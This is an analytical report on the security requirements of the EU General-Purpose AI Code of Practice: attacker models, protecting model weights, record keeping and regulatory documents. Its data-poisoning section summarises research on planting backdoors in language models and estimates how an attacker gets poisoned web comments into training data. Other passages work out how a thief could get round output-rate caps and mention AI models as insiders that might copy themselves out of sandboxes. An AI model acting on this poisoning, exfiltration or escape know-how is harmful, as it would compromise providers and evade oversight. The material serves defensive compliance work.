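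Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Both are within the limits of RAND's category one, the amateur. At that price, the $1 million budget of category three would pay for about 20,000 runs.

These figures do not mean that an amateur can now steal a leading model. The Institute switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the AI a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The servers that hold a leading company's weights should be among the hardest targets.

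Evidence from real attacks also suggests that AI has so far made familiar methods cheaper and faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that AI was increasing attackers' speed, scale and persistence and cutting their costs, but that they were not exploiting new weaknesses. In the study of AI know-how by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts judged that even amateurs could exploit familiar weaknesses such as exposed passwords and wrongly configured systems. An attacker with cheap AI agents can search for these continuously.

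This leaves providers unsure how to read the Code's minimum. If the attacker can spend the EUR 1 million on AI, the minimum attacker becomes stronger with each new model, and defences that met the goal last year may no longer do so. If the minimum means ten human professionals, it stays the same while real gangs with the same budget become more dangerous. The glossary supports both readings because it mentions both the people and the money. The first fits the Code's purpose better, since a stolen model does the same harm however it was stolen.

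A provider such as Larkfield could settle the matter by adding to its goal that the outside group uses the best AI models anyone can buy or download, and by dating the statement. It would then have to revisit the goal as those models improve. The Code requires signatories to reassess their Frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to believe their security measures have become, or are likely to become, much less effective. An annual review may be too infrequent, because the best model the Institute had tested by April 2026 could break into a small, weakly defended network, and by December two models had broken into one with stronger security controls.

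## The security measures a provider must describe

After naming the attackers it means to stop, a provider must choose measures that would stop them. Measure 6.2 of the Code requires "appropriate security mitigations", and Appendix 4 of the chapter that Samwald and colleagues drafted lists 25 mitigations in five groups. Each entry pairs an objective with a measure. For example, the provider must achieve "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters" through an internal register of the devices and locations that hold them. The Model Report must describe every measure and explain how they meet the Security Goal.

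The list is a minimum, and a provider whose security goal includes stopping state attackers will need to do more. It is also vague, with only two entries that include a number an outsider could check. Encryption must offer at least 256-bit security, and the provider must check who has access to the weights at least every six months. Other measures need only be "regular", "frequent" or "strong". The Code seldom specifies what evidence to keep, so a provider has to work out which records would convince an auditor. Records that a company's systems produce automatically are usually more convincing than a policy document, which describes what staff ought to do.

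### General security

The first group would suit any company with something to steal.

| Objective | Listed measure | A record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent unauthorised network access | Strong sign-in rules, 802.1X, zero trust, a separate guest network | What happened when a tester plugged an unknown laptop into an office socket |
| Reduce the risk of social engineering (tricking staff) | Email filtering | How many test phishing emails got through |
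| Reduce the risk from malware and portable devices | A policy on removable media | A list of computers that accept memory sticks, with a reason for each |
| Reduce the risk that attackers exploit software flaws | Regular software updates | The number of days between each update's release and its installation |

The 802.1X standard requires a device to prove its identity before it can join a wired or wireless network. In a zero trust design, the company's systems check every request for data, including requests from inside the office, so an intruder who gets onto the network still can't reach much.

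The entry on social engineering has a broad objective, but the measure it lists, email filtering, is narrow. A filter would not stop a caller who imitates the chief executive's voice and asks a technician to reset a password. A provider that only installs a filter has adopted the listed measure but would struggle to show that it meets a Security Goal that includes protection against a well-funded criminal gang.

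### Stored and running weights

The register of copies is harder to keep than it sounds, because a model has more copies than most people would guess. For example, the imaginary company Larkfield saves its unfinished model every six hours so that a crash won't destroy its work, which produces 360 saved versions over a 90-day training run. Engineers then make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. There are also copies in backups and on each group of servers that handles customer requests, and an outside tester may have one too.

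A useful register entry would give the version, the device and site, the reason for the copy, the person responsible for it, and the dates of its creation and deletion. The register alone can't show whether any copies are missing from it, so the security team has to search the company's storage for weights and compare what it finds with the register. The team can look for exact copies by their digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Compressing or altering a file changes its fingerprint, so the team should also look for any very large file it can't explain. A report that the last search found three unregistered copies, which staff deleted within a day, is better evidence than a bare statement that the register is up to date.

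The Code also requires access management on every device that stores weights, with alerts when someone copies the weights to an "unmanaged" device, one that the provider's security staff do not control. The objective is to prevent such copying, and an alert may come too late, so the provider should record whether its systems block the copy or only report it. The security team can test this by trying to copy a harmless file of similar size to an unmanaged device.

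Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with the key can read them. The Code calls for at least 256-bit security in storage and in transit, which means that the fastest known attack would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A machine making a trillion trillion attempts a second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years. Stealing the key is more practical, so the Code asks providers to keep keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that can withhold a key if someone has changed the software that starts the computer.

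The requirement for 256-bit security covers weights sent over a network as well as weights in storage. Many companies encrypt files with AES-256, a standard method that provides 256-bit security. But two computers that send weights over a network must first agree on a key, and many common ways of doing so provide only about 128-bit security. Today's computers can't break 128-bit security, so the practical risk is small, but a provider that writes "we use AES-256" has shown only that its storage meets the requirement. Better documentation would give the encryption method for each storage system and network link, list who can use the keys, and report what happened when a tester removed a drive from a server and tried to read it.

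To run the model, a server has to decrypt the weights. The Code allows this only in "non-persistent memory", which loses its contents when the power goes off, so a thief who carries off the server cannot read the weights. Many computers automatically copy memory to disk when it runs short or when a program crashes. The provider should record that it has switched off both functions on the servers that run the model.

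An administrator who controls the server may still be able to read the weights from memory while the model is running. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. After the server loads the software that runs the model into this environment, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, a step called attestation. A separate key server releases the key to the weights only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches one on a list of approved programs. If someone has altered the software to copy the weights elsewhere, its fingerprint won't match and the key server won't release the key.

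This doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw, or if an engineer can add her own program to the approved list. The most useful records are therefore the approved list, the names of those who can change it, and the key server's log, including requests it refused. The provider should also state what share of the servers running the model lack this protection.

The last measure in the group limits access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to people who need it, and includes regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised devices. Door logs and dated inspection reports would provide evidence of both. Larkfield can't produce these records for its leased sites unless its contract obliges the landlord to hand them over.

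### Software and people with access

Most people use a model through an interface, such as the program that passes customers' questions to it and returns the answers, without direct access to the file of weights. A hardened interface lets people use the model but makes the weights difficult to copy. The Code requires providers to limit how many people have access without this protection, but it sets no number. Dated counts would at least show whether the group is growing.

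The six-monthly access review covers people and programs. It should start from a list exported from the access system, because a list that managers keep by hand will miss forgotten accounts. Someone who knows the work then confirms or removes each entry. Each program needs a named owner who can explain why it still has access. The company also has to remove outdated access between reviews, since an engineer who changes teams the day after a review could otherwise keep her old access for six months. The evidence is the exported lists from before and after the review, the decision on each entry, and the time of each removal. An auditor should doubt that the entries were read if a manager approved all 400 of them in ten minutes.

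The security team must also look for flaws and leaks in any software that can reach the weights, or the provider may instead use automated reviews at least as strict as the strictest it uses for other sensitive code. That standard depends on the provider's own practices, so a provider whose automated reviews are all poor would meet it. The provider should name the tools it uses and report the results.

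### Limiting how fast weights can leave

Model weights take up far more space than most secrets, such as passwords. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Over a network link of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second, a thief could send out the whole model in about 4.4 hours.

The Code suggests "output rate limiting", a cap on how much data can leave, as one way to harden interfaces. If only 10 gigabytes can leave each day, the same theft takes 200 days. The attackers in the Code's minimum work for "several months", so many of them would not have that long, and the security team would have far more time to notice.

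The thief can shorten the wait by compressing the model's weights to half a byte each before sending them. Engineers often do this to make a model cheaper to run, though it usually reduces its quality somewhat. The thief might also take over several accounts, which helps if each account has its own cap.

| Conditions | Time to send out the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second, no cap | 4.4 hours |
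| Cap of 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days |
| The same cap, weights compressed to half a byte each | 50 days |
| Compressed weights and four accounts, each with its own cap | 12.5 days |

The sentence "we limit output rates" would be true in the last three cases. To let a reader tell them apart, the provider should record:

- the size of the cap, and whether it applies to each account, each server or the whole site
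- every route out that it covers, including backup links
- the size of the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing
- who can raise or suspend the cap, for example to move weights to another data centre, and each time someone has done so
- whether the system cuts off traffic at the cap or only sends an alert

A cap also has to allow for the model's normal output. Ten gigabytes holds about 1.7 billion words of English, so 17 million users who each received 100 words would reach a cap of that size. A popular chatbot needs a higher limit on the route that carries its answers, or a separate limit for each group of servers. In either case, the provider should explain how it would detect weights hidden among the answers.

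### Insiders

Background checks are meant to stop people who seek a job in order to get access to the weights. The Code requires checks for employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights or the systems that manage access to those weights, and for those who "might reasonably obtain" such access. A new engineer may therefore need a check before she gets access to the weights. Larkfield would also have to decide whether its landlord's technicians count as contractors, and it would be hard to argue that they don't, because its Security Goal names them.

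The Code does not specify what a check should cover or how often to repeat it. Employers typically confirm a person's identity, qualifications and previous jobs, and look for a criminal record where the law allows. EU data protection law restricts the use of criminal records. A check covers only the past, so it won't reveal that a foreign agency approached an engineer three years after she was hired. As evidence, the provider can take the list of people from its latest access review and add the date of each person's check. An auditor can then look for missing dates without reading anyone's private history.

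Providers must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The number of concerns staff have reported since the training gives some idea of whether it worked, while attendance records show only who attended.

Other measures in this group cover AI models and training data. The Code calls for isolated environments (sandboxes) to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company. The provider should list every connection that crosses the sandbox's boundary. It should also test whether the sandbox can be broken out of, preferably using its most capable model as the attacker, and record the attempts. A diagram of the intended isolation is weak evidence on its own, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The last measure is to check training data for signs of tampering, such as data poisoning.

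### Testing, monitoring and outside reviews

The last group of measures tests whether the others work. An outside security review could be the most persuasive evidence in the Model Report, but the Code's requirement for one is weak. The objective is external validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the measure is regular independent reviews "as appropriate". The provider makes both judgements first, so a company that trusts its own security team could decide that it needs no review. The Code is stricter about tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, for which a provider must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than a safe existing one or the provider has searched and found nobody qualified.

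It is also odd for a lack of in-house expertise to be the only reason for an outside review. Skilled teams miss their own mistakes too, and they have an interest in reporting good news to their employer.

When a provider commissions a review, the reviewer must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. Someone has to pay for the review, so this can't exclude every paid reviewer, but it would probably exclude a small firm that earns most of its income from one provider. The provider must include any available report with its Model Report, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. A good report covers which attacker the reviewers imitated, which systems they could examine, how long they had and what they found. The provider can add the date it fixed each problem. A review of only the company's public website is poor evidence of how well the model weights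 are protected.

The Code also calls for frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the company as an intruder would, and for competitive bug bounty programmes, which pay members of the public for finding flaws in its public-facing systems. The provider must give outsiders a secure way to report security problems. It must also carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing", in which a tester might pose as a recruiter for a rival and offer an engineer money for information. Most companies would find this awkward to explain to their staff, and employment law may limit it in some countries, so providers may well want to replace it with another measure.

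For detection, the provider must install monitoring tools on all its networks and devices and have a security team respond to their alerts. The tools watch individual computers for suspicious behaviour or look for signs of intrusion in network traffic. To check coverage, an auditor can compare the company's inventory with the list of devices that send data to the monitoring system. If Larkfield owns 5,000 computers and only 4,800 appear on that list, it should explain why the other 200 are missing. The team's response times matter as much as the tools' coverage. Without a cap on outgoing data, Larkfield's staff would have about four hours to notice and stop a theft, which may not be enough on a Sunday night.

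### Replacing a listed measure

Measure 6.2 lets a provider replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, for reasons such as the company's "organisational context and digital infrastructure". The provider doesn't need permission in advance, but it must justify the replacement in its Model Report, and the AI Office can then object.

Larkfield, for example, might keep its encryption keys in a hardware security module, a central tamper-resistant device that serves many machines, instead of on a chip in each server. The objective is to prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage and in transit. To justify the change, Larkfield could explain that one central device is easier to guard than thousands of chips, state who can use the keys, and attach test results showing that a stolen server can't decrypt its own drives.

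The rule is less demanding when the objective is loose. Eight of the 25 objectives require only "reduction of the risk" of something, without stating by how much. A cap of 10 terabytes a day technically reduces the risk of theft, but a thief could still take Larkfield's 2 terabytes in under five hours. The AI Office therefore needs to compare a replacement with both the objective and the Security Goal.

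Five entries, on encryption, confidential computing, outside reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties, include the words "as appropriate", which give the provider further discretion. The entry on encryption combines the phrase with "always", so it is unclear whether a provider may ever store weights unencrypted. A provider can argue that one of these measures isn't appropriate in its case, and might then claim that it has not deviated from the list and owes no justification. But the Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so cost or inconvenience alone does not make a measure inappropriate. A provider that omits a measure must also still meet the objective. Without confidential computing, for example, it must still prevent unauthorised access to weights while the model is running, and should describe how.

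### Introducing measures in stages

Measure 6.2 lets providers introduce the security measures in stages as a model's capabilities increase. A model in its first week of training can do very little, so few people would want to steal it, but it may be worth stealing two months later.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based mainly on an earlier draft of the Code, shows how a company might write such a plan. Its imaginary developer commits to reaching RAND's SL3 before developing a model that could carry out state-scale cyberattacks cheaply or guide non-experts in making chemical or biological weapons. It commits to SL4 or higher before developing a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress or replace junior AI researchers. Both deadlines fall before development because a thief can steal a dangerous model as soon as it exists, even if it is unreleased. The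 developer therefore has to rely on forecasts, since it can't test a model it hasn't trained. METR also warned that nobody had yet developed the SL4 measures, which makes the SL4 commitment much harder to keep than the SL3 one.

It is unclear whether a provider that introduces its security measures in stages may temporarily lack protection against the Code's minimum set of attackers. The Code allows staging for the measures, but its requirement to plan for criminal groups and insiders applies to the Security Goal and has no such allowance. On the safer reading, the provider sets the full goal from the start and records which measures are still missing, what capability will trigger each one, and how long each will take to install. An auditor needs these details to tell whether a missing measure was postponed as planned or neglected.

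### How the list changed during drafting

The Code's drafters first tried a checklist, then almost abandoned it. In December 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set RAND's SL3 as the target and introduced each list of measures with "This will include, but is not limited to". A provider would have had to adopt every item. The draft also proposed performance indicators, one of which was applying the measures to 100% of copies of unreleased weights.

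*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called these expectations "overly prescriptive". It asked for measures based on risk and outcomes, and for the Code to leave more detail to technical standards. The complaint has some merit, because a company with a better way to store keys than a Trusted Platform Module would have gained nothing from also installing the chips.

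The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) turned the lists into "illustrative examples" joined by the word "or". A provider could choose its own measures as long as they met SL3 or an equivalent. The drafters said they were responding to feedback about prescriptiveness. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a later submission, no longer contained an objection to the security lists, only a request that the drafters merge the security commitment with overlapping ones.

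The third draft was stricter than the second in some respects. It required SL4 or an equivalent from providers that could foresee attacks by adversaries of that strength, whereas the second draft had only encouraged it. It was also the first draft to count AI models as possible insiders. The final text of July 2025 kept the rule on insiders but dropped the SL4 requirement.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
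|---|---|---|---|
| Listed measures | Compulsory | Examples | Compulsory unless the provider justifies a replacement |
| Target | SL3 | SL3 or equivalent | The provider's Security Goal, with a minimum list of attackers |
| State attackers | SL4 encouraged | SL4 or equivalent if foreseeable | Left to the Security Goal |
| Unreleased know-how | Covered | Covered | No longer mentioned |
| Named security standards | Measures must be in line with them | Measures must accord with them | Provider reports how far it follows relevant standards |
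| Storing weights on dedicated devices | Compulsory | Example | Absent |
| Confidential computing | Once available and practical | Example, if feasible | As appropriate |
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited reviewer | Example: regular, as necessary | Regular, as appropriate, if in-house expertise is inadequate |
| Integrity tests of staff | Absent | Absent | Compulsory unless replaced |

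The new wording on confidential computing may be stricter than it seems. Under the third draft, a provider could have pointed out that its chips didn't support the technology, but the final Code requires it to argue that the technology isn't necessary to reduce the risk. That argument is harder to make for a company whose model is dangerous.

The principles in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include making measures specific enough for providers to know how to meet them and keeping the Code up to date with rapid technological change. These aims are difficult to combine. A fixed list of measures is easy to check, even for a regulator with few security experts, and it lets outsiders compare companies. But a company can complete every item and still be easy to steal from, and the items go out of date. Objectives last longer and leave room for better methods, but the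 regulator then has to judge whether each company's choices work, often from the company's own description.

The final arrangement is better for documentation than either draft. Under the third draft, a provider could have left out encryption without having to defend that particular choice. Now the provider must state the omission and the reason for it in the Model Report, so the AI Office knows where to look first. The drawback is that there is no longer a fixed external target, since each provider sets its own Security Goal.

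The listed measures will still become outdated. When the final text came out, the drafters asked the European Commission to review and update it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in exceptional cases. Between reviews, a provider that considers a listed measure obsolete can use the deviation rule to replace it, but nothing in the list will prompt a less attentive provider to do so.

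## Training data and computing infrastructure

The European Commission lists 25 security measures in Appendix 4 of the Code. Eleven mention model weights, and only one mentions training data. None deals specifically with algorithms or research code, although recital 115 of the AI Act names algorithms, servers and data sets alongside weights. General measures such as multi-factor login protect everything on a company's network, including its data and code. But a provider could adopt every measure and still be unable to say where its training data came from or who has changed it.

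That check also covers less than its objective, which is to reduce "the risk of sabotage to model training and use". An intruder could sabotage training just as well by changing a line of the training code, which a check of the data would not detect. A careful provider would therefore protect its research code too, for example by having a second engineer approve every change, and would keep a record of the approvals.

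### How much poison it takes

Much of the research on data poisoning concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a certain word or phrase, the trigger, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker chose. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to come across it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. These documents were meant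 to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

Attacks using 100 poisoned documents failed, but attacks using 250 succeeded at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If an attack had required 0.1%, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

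Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the team did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested both a more harmful behaviour and its survival. The researchers poisoned only the text for the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. A different kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of requests in the largest model, and on 1.4% in a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents. So 250 documents may be enough for gibberish, but there is no good evidence yet that so few can reliably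 plant a complicated behaviour.

Other results are more reassuring. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on clean human preference data deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues used poisoned data to make models favour one company over a rival, and found that larger models kept less of this bias after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The two teams planted different behaviours and trained their models differently, and all their models were far smaller than the leading ones, so it is unclear which trend holds in leading models.

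Poisoned text also has to reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for comments that an attacker posts on other people's web pages. In a sample of 181,857 pages from a large public collection, 3.4% had a comment section. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and the usual filters then let through 5.5% of the pages. Each page an attacker tries therefore has about a 0.13% chance of success, and getting 250 documents through would take roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They used the filters of openly documented data sets. A leading company's private filters may be better or worse, and outsiders can't judge them unless the company describes them.

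A provider may not notice a backdoor attack by checking whether its model has become worse overall. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how corrupted training text affects a model's ability to predict clean text. The damage roughly followed the formula Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the share of corrupted text, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. General damage therefore depends on the share of corrupted text, which is tiny in a backdoor attack. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

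Given these findings, the Code's check for tampering is hard to carry out well. If an attacker has planted 2,500 poisoned documents, a filter that removes 90% of them still leaves 250. Poisoned documents may also be hard to detect, because the most effective ones in Hu and colleagues' experiments read like ordinary technical writing. They recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out and treating the origin of training data as part of security.

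### What a useful record contains

Suppose that six months after releasing its model, Larkfield learns that someone planted a backdoor on a popular programming forum. It needs to know whether it collected pages from that forum, on which dates, whether its filters removed them, and which models it trained on the rest. If it can't determine this, it may have to choose between ignoring the warning and retraining everything.

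| Entry | What it should give | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The web address or supplier, and the date of collection | Which documents came from a suspect site |
| Cryptographic hash | A digital fingerprint of each batch, taken on arrival and after each processing step | Whether anyone altered the batch afterwards |
| Custody | Each move and processing step, with the version of the program and the person responsible | Where in the process a change happened |
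| Access | Who could change the data, and when | Which accounts to investigate |
| Screening | The filters used, what they removed, and how they did in tests | How much poison probably got through |

The record also needs to list every model that trained on each batch, including smaller models and experiments, since engineers may reuse those later.

A matching hash shows that a batch has not changed since Larkfield received it, but it doesn't reveal poisoned data that was already on the web page. A hash can catch an earlier change only if someone trustworthy calculated it before that change. For example, some data sets are only lists of web addresses, and Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker could buy addresses on such a list and change the pages. If the people who made the list had published a hash of each page, Larkfield could detect the buyer's changes when it downloaded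 the pages.

The most persuasive entry on data screening is a test result. Larkfield's security team could write a few hundred harmless documents that resemble known kinds of poisoned data, mark them, add them to the incoming data, and count how many the filters catch. The count wouldn't show for certain whether the filters catch unknown kinds of poisoned data, but it would be better evidence than a list of filters.

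The closest official description of such a record is *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and their partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends a signed database of where data came from, which staff can add to but not delete from. It also recommends hashes, access controls, a check of data before the company takes it in, and that each person who revises a data set sign the new version digitally. The guidance covers four of the five entries in the table in more detail than the Code, and the fifth, screening, more briefly. It says suspicious data "should not be stored", but its only advice on checking data is to do so as far as possible.

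The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that use AI in their daily work, so parts of it fit model providers poorly. It advises using only data from authoritative sources "to the extent possible", which a company that trains on a large part of the web can do only to a limited degree. The agencies also want developers of general models to certify to their customers that the training data contained no known compromised data, which could affect providers more. A provider without a record of its sources could hardly sign such a certificate honestly. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, it could be accurate even if the model had a backdoor that nobody had found.

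### Who controls a rented data centre

Article 55 makes the provider responsible for protecting the model's physical infrastructure, and renting the infrastructure doesn't pass that duty to the owner. But renting does change what the provider can control and see, to a degree that depends on what it rents.

| | Own machines in a leased building | Rented machines | A service that runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
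| Building, guards and power | Landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Servers, chips and their built-in software | Provider | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Operating system | Provider | Usually the provider | Cloud company |
| User accounts and permissions | Provider | Provider | Provider |

Larkfield is in the first column. It can document its own servers in full, but the landlord employs the guards and keeps the door logs. If it later rents machines from a cloud company for extra capacity, it will also be unable to inspect that hardware directly. In every column the provider decides who on its staff may use the model, and a mistake in granting access can expose the weights even if the cloud company guards its buildings well.

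A provider can pass on the owner's evidence for the parts it doesn't control, usually a report by an independent auditor. Before relying on a report, Larkfield should check that it covers the right buildings and months, and what kind of attacker the auditor had in mind. An auditor writing for thousands of ordinary customers may never have considered an attack by ten professionals with EUR 1 million. Larkfield should also check what the auditor assumed about customers, for example that they encrypt their own drives.

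The contract matters as much as the report. Besides access to the door logs, the contract should give Larkfield the right to show the report to the AI Office, inspect the site, and be told quickly about a break-in. A small provider may not get these terms from a large cloud company, in which case the provider should state in its documentation what it could not check.

Technology can reduce how much the provider has to take on trust. Confidential computing, which shields a running model from the machine's administrators, ranked fourth in importance among the priorities Gekker and colleagues collected from experts. Their version protects code and data as well as weights, whereas the Code's measure covers only weights. A tamper-proof module for holding weights ranked eighth, but it still has to be designed and built.

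### Physical access, firmware and suppliers

The Code's limits on entry to data centres also apply to rented sites. A list of who entered isn't enough to show that a provider meets them, because it doesn't record why each person was there. A useful log distinguishes a guard's patrol from a technician's visit to a particular cabinet, names the work order, and records any part that left the building. It also records failed drives separately, since a manufacturer may want a broken drive back under warranty while the drive still holds a copy of the weights. The NSA guidance tells organisations to erase working drives securely before reusing or retiring them. The provider has to destroy a drive that is too broken to erase, unless it encrypted the drive and kept the key elsewhere.

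Firmware is the software built into chips and circuit boards, and it starts before the operating system. Many servers also have a small separate computer through which administrators can control the machine remotely, even when it appears to be off. An attacker who alters either kind of firmware can keep access after the operating system is reinstalled, and the usual monitoring tools may not detect the change. None of the Code's measures mentions firmware, although regular updates and the signed start-up checks of confidential computing help. A provider that owns its servers can record the firmware version on each one, compare its hash with the manufacturer's, and list who can install a new version. A provider that rents servers has to ask the cloud company for those records or for a signed report from the chip.

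Even that signed report depends on a supplier, since it proves nothing if someone has stolen the manufacturer's signing keys. The Code has no general entry on suppliers and covers them mainly through background checks on contractors. A provider could fill this gap with a short list of the suppliers whose failure would expose weights or training data, stating what each can access and how the provider would learn of a break-in there. The list should also include companies that label or write training examples, since the fine-tuning experiments suggest that a modest number of bad examples can be enough to compromise a model.

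### Other EU cybersecurity laws

Two other EU laws already require some of these companies to manage security and report attacks. One of them, the NIS2 Directive, sets basic cybersecurity rules for important organisations in 18 sectors, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AI model development is not one of these sectors, but digital infrastructure is, which includes cloud and data-centre companies above a certain size. Larkfield's landlord is therefore probably subject to NIS2 even if Larkfield is not. A company that sells both cloud computing and AI models has NIS2 duties for its cloud business, and if it trains its models in the same data centres, it can use many of the same records for NIS2 and the AI Act. For a company that only sells access to its models, whether NIS2 applies may depend on whether that access counts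 as a cloud service, which is open to argument.

Organisations covered by NIS2 must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notice. They must also manage the risks from their suppliers.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software products sold in the EU to design them securely and fix their flaws. It applies in full from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting began in September 2026. The act applies to a model provider if customers install its software, such as a coding assistant, but generally not to a chatbot that runs only on a website. It also applies to the makers of the servers and network equipment the provider buys, which should in time make firmware easier to check.

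If an attacker uses a flaw in the firmware of rented servers to copy Larkfield's weights, the manufacturer reports the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act, the cloud company reports the break-in under NIS2, and Larkfield reports the theft to the AI Office. But Larkfield can report only what it knows, and the cloud company may not realise that the machines held a valuable model. This is another reason for Larkfield to write a deadline for warnings into its contract.

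The Commission's action plan of July 2026 explains how these laws should work together as AI makes attacks faster. *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Revera, notes that the plan creates no new obligations, and Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes it as mostly recommendations. Several of its nine key actions involve using AI to defend other organisations, such as by finding and fixing flaws in widely used open-source software. The plan also urges companies to install security updates faster, because AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a flaw.

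Two parts of the plan could change what providers have to show. The European Commission intends to propose criteria for the outside evaluators that the Code calls for, and to support a European centre for evaluating AI models from 2027. The centre would test what models can do and whether providers' safeguards work. It is unclear from the plan whether those safeguards include the protection of weights and data centres, and testing that protection would take different skills from testing a model.

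The plan adds almost nothing on poisoned data. It says companies must assess and reduce the risk "in line with relevant provisions of the AI Act". For a provider that follows the Code, this means applying its one measure on checking training data for signs of tampering.

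## The documents: contents, deadlines and readers

A provider that follows the Code describes its security in several documents. The Framework sets out its general approach, the Model Report covers one model in detail, and incident reports describe what has gone wrong. The provider also keeps records that the AI Office can ask to see, and it may have to publish summaries.

### The Framework

Under Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's Code, providers give a "high-level description" of the measures they have in place or plan to introduce. On security, the most useful entry is the outline of what the provider will need at each risk tier, with its estimate of when its models will reach the next one. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the provider must explain its assumptions. If Larkfield expects its models to reach the next tier in nine months but needs two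 years to build a more secure site, the AI Office can see from the Framework alone that the site won't be ready in time.

The Framework must also state who is responsible for managing risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study published by the European Commission in 2026, lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A provider can satisfy the Code by, among other things, assigning monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. A head of research who wants the weights on more machines would have a conflict of interest in monitoring how many machines have them.

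Measure 1.1 does not list incident response or record keeping among the Framework's contents. An outline by METR (2025) includes headings for both, because the high-level description has to cover everything the provider does to follow the Code's safety and security chapter.

The provider must "confirm" the Framework, which means that everyone who has to approve it under the company's own rules has done so. It must do this no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that its model has reached, or will reach, the Act's threshold for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets the Framework within five business days of confirmation, so it should have the document before release. Each later update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes with the reasons for them.

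In the yearly review of the Framework, the provider assesses whether the Framework will suit its models over the next 12 months and whether the provider has followed it. The review must record every failure to follow the Framework and the reason for it. Measure 1.4 requires the provider to send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, but not the yearly review. If Larkfield skipped an access review that its Framework required, the AI Office might learn of it only by asking.

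### The Model Report

A Framework might state that Larkfield encrypts its weights, while the Model Report has to explain how it does so for a particular model. Measure 7.3(3) requires the provider to describe:

- its Security Goal
- all the security measures it has implemented
- how these measures meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with relevant international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on securing model weights
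- if it has deviated from a measure on the Code's list, why the alternative achieves the same objective

The provider has to report how far it follows published standards, but it does not have to follow any. A provider with unusual systems could state that it follows none and still meet the requirement, as long as it explains how its measures stop the attackers named in its security goal.

The report covers only measures that the provider has "implemented". A measure that Larkfield has postponed, as the Code allows, could therefore be missing from the report, and the AI Office would have to compare the report with the Code's list of 25 measures to notice. Larkfield could help by giving each of the 25 its own row, with a planned date for any it has not yet implemented. Elsewhere in the report, the provider must outline new security measures it intends to introduce for future versions and more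 advanced models.

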